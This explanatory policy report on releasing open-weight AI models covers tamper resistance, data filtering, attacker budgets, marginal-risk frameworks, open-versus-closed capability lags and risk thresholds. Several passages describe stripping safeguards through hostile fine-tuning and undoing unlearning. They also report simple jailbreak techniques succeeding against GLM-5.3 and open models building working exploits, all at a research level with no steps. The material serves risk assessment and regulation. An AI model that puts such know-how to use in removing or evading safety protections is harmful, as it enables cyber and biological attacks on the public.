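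Some researchers try to make a dangerous ability hard to restore once a developer has removed it, a property called tamper resistance. To measure it, an evaluator fine-tunes the protected model on material from the forbidden subject and records how much training the model needs to match an unprotected one. A regulator could then set a threshold, such as allowing release only if an outside team with $100,000 fails to restore the ability.

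Many protections are added after the main training. "Unlearning" methods, for instance, try to make a finished model forget a subject. Casper and colleagues found that researchers who design such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, each of which is one update of the weights.

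Part of that gap may come from the units, since one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. But there are other reasons to expect designers' figures to be too high. A small change in the training settings can make a failed attack succeed, and a defence that survives one kind of attack may fail against another. Designers also have little incentive to keep looking for an attack that breaks the defence they have just built.

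Figures from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker, according to *TamperBench* (2026). It tries to produce comparable figures by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with a common toolkit.

A careless test can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still competent, so *A Few Steps Further* (2026) does not count an attack as successful if the model produces harmful answers but has lost its fluency or usefulness. An evaluator who checks only whether the model has stopped refusing would count that attack as a success.

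### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A model may be harder to modify for harmful use if it never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. In the fuller version of their filter, they flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small language model to select which ones to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

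The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such biology, more than ten times what the researchers' best post-training defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the post-training defences.

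O'Brien and colleagues themselves asked whether this was enough. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $136 at a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour.

The researchers thought good training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The biology collection they used is part of a set that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but the obstacle may shrink as models get better at producing such data. OpenAI already used o3 to make some of its biology material for gpt-oss.

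Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second defence reduced this problem, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. They pointed out that a person with a search tool could often find the same passage without the model's help. But a model might help a novice understand and apply the passage, so evaluators should test open models with search tools.

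Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later filtered more precisely by removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

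The 7,000, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a "compute penalty", measures how much ability the filter removed, not how hard the ability is to restore. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text, the filtered model needed only 13 times as many tokens as one protected by unlearning to catch up. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training.

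*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with suppression, which regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at medical text. The table gives the paper's results for a model of about one billion parameters. The last column is a calculation for a single chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, at six operations per parameter per token.

| Protection | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering | Time on one chip |
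|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× | 1.5 seconds |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 2.3 seconds |
| Filtering of individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.6 seconds |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20× | 32 seconds |

The twentyfold improvement adds only about half a minute here. Glarou and Jaggi also note that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data. Regulators should therefore ask for tamper resistance to be measured in absolute terms, preferably in dollars and hours. More encouragingly, suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. It is unclear whether this trend would continue in models hundreds of times larger, or with knowledge that is actually dangerous.

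The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. The halving may just have been too mild. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Consistent with this, Moonshot tried to filter hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model still did well on UK AISI's cyber ranges.

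### Who the attacker is and what they can spend

The main objection to worst-case testing is that the worst case depends on the attacker's resources. With enough money, an attacker could teach a model everything its developer left out, or train a new one without using the released weights. A standard that assumes an unlimited budget would therefore fail every capable open model, while one that assumes a very small budget would pass dangerous models.

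Suppose a model completes 6 of 20 simulated break-ins after $1,000 of fine-tuning, 9 after $100,000 and 12 after $1 million. The invented rule from the start of this report withholds the weights at 10 or more, so the developer may publish them if the assumed budget is $100,000 but not if it is $1 million. If a rule allows evaluators to fine-tune the model but sets no budget, they can determine the result by choosing how much to spend.

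Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description of its imagined attacker covers skill, equipment, data and money, but not time. Time matters because an attacker with two years, unlike one with two weeks, can retry failed experiments and wait for better tools.

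Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four broader tiers, which would be easier to write into a rule. The test budgets in the last column are invented.

| Tier | What they can do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with ready-made tools, without changing the weights | No fine-tuning beyond removing the refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune on a single machine with public tools | $5,000 of fine-tuning |
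| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | $200,000 |
| Well-resourced actors | Use private data, with money and computing comparable to a developer's | $5 million |

The tiers are not independent because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. A standard may therefore need two profiles, one for whoever alters the model and another for whoever uses it. For biology, evaluators might spend $200,000 on fine-tuning and then measure how much the altered model helps novices with no laboratory training. Evaluators who assumed a novice in both roles would miss the altered copies that novices can download, while assuming an expert in both might lead them to attribute to the model things the expert could have done alone.

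Tse and colleagues would judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do. This is cautious, but it may be too strict for some harms. A government weapons programme could spend $5 million on fine-tuning, but it might also have a capable model of its own and would have little reason to share the altered one. Hobbyists and small teams seem more likely to publish the models they alter. Judging a model by what a well-resourced group could do with it makes most sense for harms that such a group would carry out itself, such as a long campaign against a power grid.

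A smaller model might also deserve a stricter limit than a larger one with the same dangerous ability, because more attackers could use it. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which at first prevents many people from doing either.

Large test budgets would also be hard on small developers. OpenAI could use its own training system and specialist data, but a $5 million test might cost a start-up more than training the model did. A public institute could run the expensive tests itself.

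### How long a result lasts

The weights stay the same after release, but attackers' methods and tools improve. Suppose a dangerous alteration costs $1 million today. Ho and colleagues estimated that the cost of training models from scratch falls about sixfold a year. If fine-tuning became cheaper at the same rate, the alteration would cost about $170,000 after one year and $28,000 after two. A skilled developer working alone might then be able to afford it. However, the estimate may not apply to fine-tuning, and the cost of expert data could fall more slowly.

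Evaluators could allow for this by spending more than the attacker they are planning for. At the same rate, a result meant to hold for two years against someone with $30,000 would require a test budget of about $1.1 million now. Even that budget would not cover every improvement. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss with fairly simple software and acknowledged that more elaborate agent systems, which divide a task among several copies of a model, might have raised its scores. Other people can build such systems later without changing the weights.

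Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release. A regulator could also require retesting after changes that other people make, such as a new agent tool that sharply improves similar models. The regulator could not recall the weights after a bad result, but it could warn hospitals and banks before attackers find the same capability, and use the result to decide how large a safety margin the next model needs.

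## Added risk over what is already available

A fine-tuned model may be very good at breaking into networks, but criminals may already have another tool that works as well. In that case, withholding the weights would protect hardly anyone. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose network attacks will cost hospitals $400 million next year if a developer withholds a model and $420 million if it publishes the weights. The $400 million is the baseline, and the additional $20 million is the model's marginal risk. The baseline depends on what attackers could use instead, which people can disagree about even when they agree about the model's abilities.

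### Six steps for estimating added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The 25 researchers who wrote it came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. The paper sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk and works through two cases as they stood in early 2024.

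| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | People alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
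| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Real incidents, and fine-tuned models that non-experts can use against particular people |
| 5. Judge how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone, so only specially tailored versions and the images themselves are realistic targets |
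| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The result for software flaws no longer held by October 2026, when *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, so fixing flaws, one of the main defences in step 3, also helped it build the attacks.

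Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that the studies could not show on their own that open models had added to the harms, not that the harms were imaginary. This leaves open who has to supply the missing evidence. If a government may restrict a release only after someone has demonstrated added risk, it must allow release whenever the research is too incomplete to show that risk.

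The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, as its designers acknowledge. It does not include a comparison of a release's benefits and risks, and it cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### NTIA's stricter test

NTIA's 2024 report adopted the same idea with two changes. First, it counted only the risk that a future release would add beyond that of the open models already available, while Kapoor and colleagues start from the risk that would exist without any open models.

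Suppose attacks would cost $400 million a year with no open models. A first open model raises this to $420 million, and a second raises it to $440 million. Together, the two models add $40 million compared with a world without open models. Under NTIA's wording, the second model adds $20 million. NTIA's figure is the right one for deciding whether to withhold the second model, since nobody can withdraw the first. But NTIA's approach also means the baseline rises with each release.

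NTIA's other change was to require that a risk be greater than the same risk from each of three baselines: closed models, other technologies and existing open models. Kapoor and colleagues let analysts choose a baseline as long as they explain it. Under NTIA's rule, the smallest difference decides the result, so adding a baseline can make the added risk look smaller but not larger. In comments, GitHub suggested comparing with books and internet searches as well as closed models, and the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested smaller models that would be harder to control.

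### Kimi K3 against each baseline

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The table shows what it would add for someone with no hacking skill who relies entirely on the tool. The zero for web search is an assumption, since nobody seems to have tested such a person on this network with only web search.

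| What the person could use instead | Steps completed without Kimi K3 | Added by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | 11 | 6 |
| Leading closed models, if safeguards always stop the attack | 0 | 17 |
| Leading closed models, if safeguards never stop it | 28.5 | None |
| Kimi K3 itself, as a hosted service | 17 | None |

Government reports often give more than one of these comparisons. CAISI, for example, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both supporters and opponents of a release could cite such a report.

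The closed-model rows depend on how well the safeguards work. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it was given.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from the comparison. More persistent attackers might do better against Claude. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are safer without checking their defences.

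An attacker will use whichever tool works best. Suppose a closed model completes 28.5 steps when the attacker gets past its safeguards and none otherwise. If the attacker gets past them half the time, the closed model averages about 14 steps, more than GLM-5.2's 11, and Kimi K3 adds about three. If the attacker gets past them a tenth of the time, GLM-5.2 is the better alternative and Kimi K3 adds six. Above a success rate of about 60%, Kimi K3 adds nothing. These estimates leave out the chance that the closed model's developer will notice the attacker and close the account.

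Moonshot had opened a hosted service before publishing the weights, so the last row of the table is closest to the decision it faced. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attack, so publishing the weights would give attackers little new ability at first, and the larger change would be Moonshot's loss of control over the model.

These differences do not yet measure marginal risk, because they count steps completed on a test network rather than harm. Six more steps add no damage unless they complete the attack, in which case they add a great deal. Estimating the harm also requires figures for how many people would attempt an attack, whom they would target, and how well those targets could defend themselves.

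### Measuring the lag behind closed models

Closed models improve every few months, so a comparison with them needs dates as well as scores. Researchers measure the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model and counting the time between the two.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. It used 70 short tasks from a suite of 96, chosen to allow comparison with older models. Eighteen were suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

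At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI found the same pairings when it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

The seven-month figure comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on that network was longer than the headline range suggests.

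In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the wider gap on long attacks as a sign that open models can look strong on narrow tests but cope less well with unfamiliar work. UK AISI was more cautious, noting that a model might stall because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, according to UK AISI's internal tests. The institute said its new figures probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. The figures also don't cover other subjects, such as biology.

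UK AISI also compared costs at advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An open model can therefore add risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it adds no new ability.

UK AISI cautioned in July that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April, but by December they largely had. UK AISI reported that open models still lagged closed ones by roughly the same amount but had become more capable at hacking. The danger from open models can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same.

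### Why the measurements disagree

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a hacking version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines several tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this version, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some models' results come from only a few tests.

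Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

Others have also measured general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's results over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures it by the length of task a model can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests, eight of them private.

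| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, on average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a whole attack |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
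| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Much of the disagreement over how far open-weight models lag comes from testing different capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's general index, but in hacking tests on UK AISI's newer simulated networks it matched Claude Mythos 5, a model four to five months older. A regulator worried about hacking would underestimate the lag by relying on the general figure.

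The measured lag also depends on the end date. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at its release and 93 days when counted 29 days later, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. UK AISI counted up to each open model's release, but Lee and Barry counted up to October, some weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Lee and Barry's higher figure is therefore poor evidence that the lag has grown since July.

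Private tests give longer lags than public ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to public tests. Counting unreleased models would also lengthen the lag. Raschka counted only publicly available models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Even an accurate lag in months does not show how large the gap in ability is. Mozilla calculated that its estimated lag of 4.4 months meant closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. This is based on the length of task closed models can complete doubling every 5.5 months (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

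All of these figures compare what models can do, without measuring what criminals can get them to do. Anyone who argues that an open model adds no risk because it trails the closed ones is assuming that the closed models' safeguards fail. If the safeguards work, an open model released months later may still be the first to give criminals those capabilities.

### How small additions build up

Under a rule based only on added risk, a government can approve a series of releases whose combined risk it would not have accepted in a single step. Suppose the rule lets each release raise expected harm by up to 10% over the level reached after the previous one. Ten releases could then raise it to about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). If attacks cost $400 million a year at the start, they could cost about $1.04 billion a year after the tenth release. The permitted increase also grows, from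 $40 million for the first release to about $94 million for the tenth.

Ten releases may not take long, since just two companies released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro between June and November 2026. A 10% allowance would also be strict by recent standards. Kimi K3 scored 31% higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, although a 31% higher score does not mean 31% more harm.

Small increases are also easy to miss. CAISI's two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, measured weeks apart, differ by 14%. If evaluators treat an unclear difference as no difference, they could miss every step in a series of 10% increases.

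Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their framework for open-weight developers and recommend periodically reviewing cumulative trends. But part of their framework also has a moving baseline, because it sets the amount of testing by how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that outperforms them should have an outside audit and the most intensive tests, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities can therefore qualify for lighter testing than it would have needed a year earlier.

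People can also use open and closed releases to excuse each other. Uren (June 2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made it pointless to argue over access to Anthropic's restricted model. A developer of open models can likewise justify a release by pointing to closed models already on sale. If regulators accept both arguments, each release raises the baseline for judging the next one's added risk.

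### Three possible repairs

A regulator could compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, and allow a 10% increase in expected harm. If expected harm on that date is 100, a model that raises it to 110 passes and one that raises it to 121 fails. After a few years, though, the rule would block models weaker than those criminals already had. The regulator could move the date forward every January, which would limit growth in expected harm to 10% a year instead of 10% a release.

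Another fix is to cap the total harm that all developers' releases may add over a period, such as 25% in a year. If harm started at 100, releases that raised it to 110 and then 121 would pass, but a third that raised it to 133 would fail. Someone would have to keep a running total across companies and countries. Developers would also have a reason to rush, because the first to publish would use up the allowance.

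An absolute ceiling avoids both problems. If risk starts at 100 and the ceiling is 200, seven releases that each raise risk by 10% would pass and the eighth, at 214, would fail, however quickly they came. Tse and colleagues include such a ceiling and advise developers to suspend any release that crosses a "red line" for a particular danger. A ceiling requires a scale that stays fixed as models improve, and someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Once any developer has crossed the ceiling, it also blocks models that may add no risk.

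### The case for counting only added risk

People who think only added risk can justify a restriction mainly argue that withholding a model that gives criminals nothing new prevents no harm and deprives everyone else of it. NTIA gave a related reason for considering marginal risk, which was to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The software company Databricks went further in its comment to NTIA, arguing that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, even for the most capable models.

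Supporters of this view also have a good answer to the problem of accumulating harm. Total harm is the sum of the harm each release adds, so if every release's benefits exceed the harm it adds, total benefits exceed total harm, even after ten releases. On this account, the fault in the 10% rule is that it lets developers add harm without showing any benefit.

The answer works only if someone estimates each addition correctly, which is difficult when several developers are ready to release models at once. Suppose expected harm is 100 and two companies each have a model that would raise it to 150. Each company expects the other to release its model, concludes that its own release will add nothing, and goes ahead. Expected harm rises by 50, but neither company's assessment counts the increase. A regulator that assessed the two releases together would count it.

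A similar problem arises when a developer argues that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. If that takes three months and the model would add $10 million of harm a month, publishing now adds $30 million of harm, even if the benefits are much larger.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) applies this reasoning to Mythos Preview. Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had become public in April, and that the release would have accelerated an existing rise in cyberattacks. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

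The effects of releasing GLM-5.3 are an imperfect guide to what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly, because defenders had spent the months in between looking for vulnerabilities. According to Fasano and colleagues, the trusted organisations that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If that work partly explains why GLM-5.3 did little visible damage, an open model with the same abilities would have added more risk in April than in September.

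## From tolerable harm to a line for open release

To set an absolute ceiling on risk, a regulator has to decide how much harm is tolerable and have a way to tell whether a model would exceed that level. Evaluators can measure what a model does in a test but can't count the future deaths it would cause, so the regulator has to work back from the tolerable harm to a capability it will not allow in an openly released model. This converts a risk threshold, which combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, into a capability threshold.

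### Working back from deaths to a test score

In this invented example, small groups make two attempts a year to attack a city with a home-made weapon. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, so the expected toll is 20 deaths a year (2 × 0.001 × 10,000). A company wants to publish a model that would raise the chance of success to 0.2%. The release would add 20 expected deaths a year, bringing the total to 40.

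Suppose the government will tolerate no more than 10 added deaths a year. With two attempts a year, each of which would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded, the chance of success can rise by at most 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%.

To work out what a model would have to do to raise the chance that far, officials map the steps from an attempt to an attack. In this example, a group has to get the materials (10% manage it), complete the laboratory work (2%) and use the weapon before the police find them (50%). Multiplying these gives the original 0.1%. The AI model helps only with the laboratory work, so to stay within the 0.15% limit, no more than 3% of groups may complete that work (0.15% ÷ (10% × 50%) = 3%). The company's model would raise the share to 4%, which is too high.

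The limit now concerns an ability, but it is still hard to test. Researchers would have to run an uplift trial with novices, and they would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%.

Nobody is likely to run such a trial before every release, so evaluators would use a cheaper test as a stand-in, such as 100 written problems about failed experiments. If small trials suggested that models scoring under 60 gave novices no noticeable help, officials might set the cut-off at 50 to leave a margin. Even 50 could be too high, because a small trial could easily miss the one-point difference that matters here.

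The company's rule is to keep the weights private if the model solves 50 or more of the problems. This is easy to apply, but it depends on every assumption used to get from 10 deaths to 50 problems.

Developers already do something like this. In their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote that developers usually work out how an attack might happen, then use uplift studies and risk thresholds to define tiers of ability. The researchers called this process "somewhat unstructured" but recommended that NIST advise a similar approach because no best practice existed.

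### Choosing the tolerable figure

The limit of 10 deaths in the example was arbitrary. Schuett and colleagues list four ways to choose a real one. Officials can adapt a limit from another industry, weigh the harms against the benefits, survey the public, or look at the risks people already live with.

These methods can give very different answers. Suppose a regulator allows a chemical plant to expose each neighbour to at most a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Applied to a country of 60 million people, the same limit would allow 60 deaths a year. If officials instead started from an existing risk of 20 deaths a year and allowed a tenth more, the limit would be 2 additional deaths a year.

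Survey answers may depend on the wording. In this example, "ten expected deaths a year" and "a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people" describe the same risk, but people might accept one description and reject the other. They would have a reason to treat them differently, since a disaster that large could overwhelm hospitals and ten separate deaths would not. A government that shares this view can set a separate, stricter limit on the chance of a very large attack.

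### A tenfold error in one input

The number of attempts is probably the least certain figure in the example, because such groups are rare and secretive. The table shows what happens if the true number is ten times lower or higher.

| Attempts a year | Deaths added if the chance of success doubles to 0.2% | Largest share of groups that may complete the laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 2 | 12% |
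| 2 | 20 | 3% |
| 20 | 200 | 2.1% |

The estimated harm from the same release is well below the government's limit of 10 deaths in the first row and 20 times the limit in the last. The capability threshold also changes. Because 2% of groups complete the laboratory work without any model, a limit of 2.1% would rule out almost any help from one. If the number of deaths per attack is also uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the estimate of added harm ranges from 0.2 to 2,000 deaths a year.

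Waiting to see whether attacks succeed would not narrow this range much. With two attempts a year, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 98% if the company withholds the model and 96% if it publishes the weights.

NIST's first draft advised developers to deploy a model only if its estimated risk was within their limit. Schuett and colleagues objected that such estimates were too unreliable to decide deployment on their own. They drew on an earlier paper, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). It argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but that evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. It therefore recommends using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A risk estimate could still be one input to a broader judgement about release.

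Converting the threshold leaves the uncertainty in place, as the last column of the table shows, but it lets officials deal with it in advance. They can settle on a number of attempts with advice from the police and weapons specialists, and every developer then faces the same cut-off. If developers estimated the risk themselves just before a launch, one that was eager to publish could pass by assuming an attempt only every five years.

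The risk estimate is also worth keeping as a check on the test score, because the written test covers only failed experiments. Suppose another model does nothing for the laboratory work but doubles the share of groups that get the materials, from 10% to 20%. It too would add 20 deaths a year, twice what the government allows, yet it could score zero on the test.

Schuett and colleagues suggest recording this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They would ask for one from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. An early safety case could have two premises: a model below certain capability thresholds poses no unacceptable risk, and this model is below them. Test results support the second premise. The first depends on how tolerable harm was converted into capability thresholds, and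 writing that reasoning down lets critics challenge its weak assumptions. A safety case is harder to make for open weights than for a hosted service, because it has to hold for any use by anyone.

### The case for a lower threshold for open models

Schuett and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which a model may exceed if its developer has adequate safeguards in place, from red lines, which mark abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The developer of a hosted service can respond to a worrying result by adding filters and checking customers' identities. Few such measures still work after the weights are published, so many capability thresholds become red lines for a developer that plans an open release.

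In the invented example, suppose the filters on a hosted service stop 80% of the help that a model would otherwise give to attackers. For the same tolerable harm, the government could then allow a hosted model that, without its filters, would let 7% of groups complete the laboratory work. The limit for open weights would still be 3%.

In their framework for open-weight developers, Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They reason that a published model will run in many places its developer cannot see and that more kinds of people will be able to modify it, so the same ability is more likely to lead to harm.

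Open release might also encourage more people to try. If it raised the number of attempts from 2 to 2.5 a year, the limit on laboratory work would fall from 3% to 2.4%.

The argument depends on closed models having effective safeguards. If filters stop only 10% of the help, the limit for the hosted model falls from 7% to about 3.1%, almost the same as for the open one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards. They also think thresholds for open models might rise over time if the wider community finds threats early and defenders use the models to protect themselves.

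A regulator could also count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of simulated break-ins as supplied and 50% after malicious fine-tuning, and the threshold for closed models is 50%. The regulator can account for fine-tuning either by testing the fine-tuned version against the 50% threshold or by testing the version as supplied against a threshold of 30%. Testing the fine-tuned version against the 30% threshold would make the same correction twice. Some reduction may still be right, because fine-tuning tests do not capture the loss of monitoring or the larger number of users, but the regulator has to specify which version of the model the threshold applies to.

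### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions. The first is the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will use the model. The second is the threat source, which covers malicious users of differing skill, accidents, and flaws in the model itself. The third is the enabling capability, or what the model can do to make a harm possible, especially by removing a bottleneck. The fourth is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

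The environment, the threats and the capability together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more danger than society can absorb. The framework has no formula for this comparison. Its designers want an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension.

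Including resilience makes sense because a model that helps people order dangerous DNA adds less risk where every supplier screens its orders. But resilience varies from place to place, and published weights are available everywhere. A release that is tolerable in a country with good hospitals and well-funded security agencies may be intolerable in a poorer one. Tse and colleagues do not say whose resilience to count, so the developer has to decide.

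The overall judgement puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk from the open model | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from copies altered to cause harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricts or stages the release, for example through a hosted service or vetted access |
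| Red | Crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones the release and re-evaluates the model |

The red lines come from a longer framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. If an openly released model turns out to be in the red zone, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and protection depends on hosting platforms and everyone else.

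Yellow is the difficult zone for open models. A company that hosts its model can leave it there for years behind identity checks and filters, but one that plans to publish the weights will eventually have to drop those protections or abandon the plan. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to treat their estimates of the remaining risk as more uncertain for an open model than for a closed one, because the safeguards may not last. They do not specify what evidence would move a model from yellow to green.

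### Tiers and stages in other proposals

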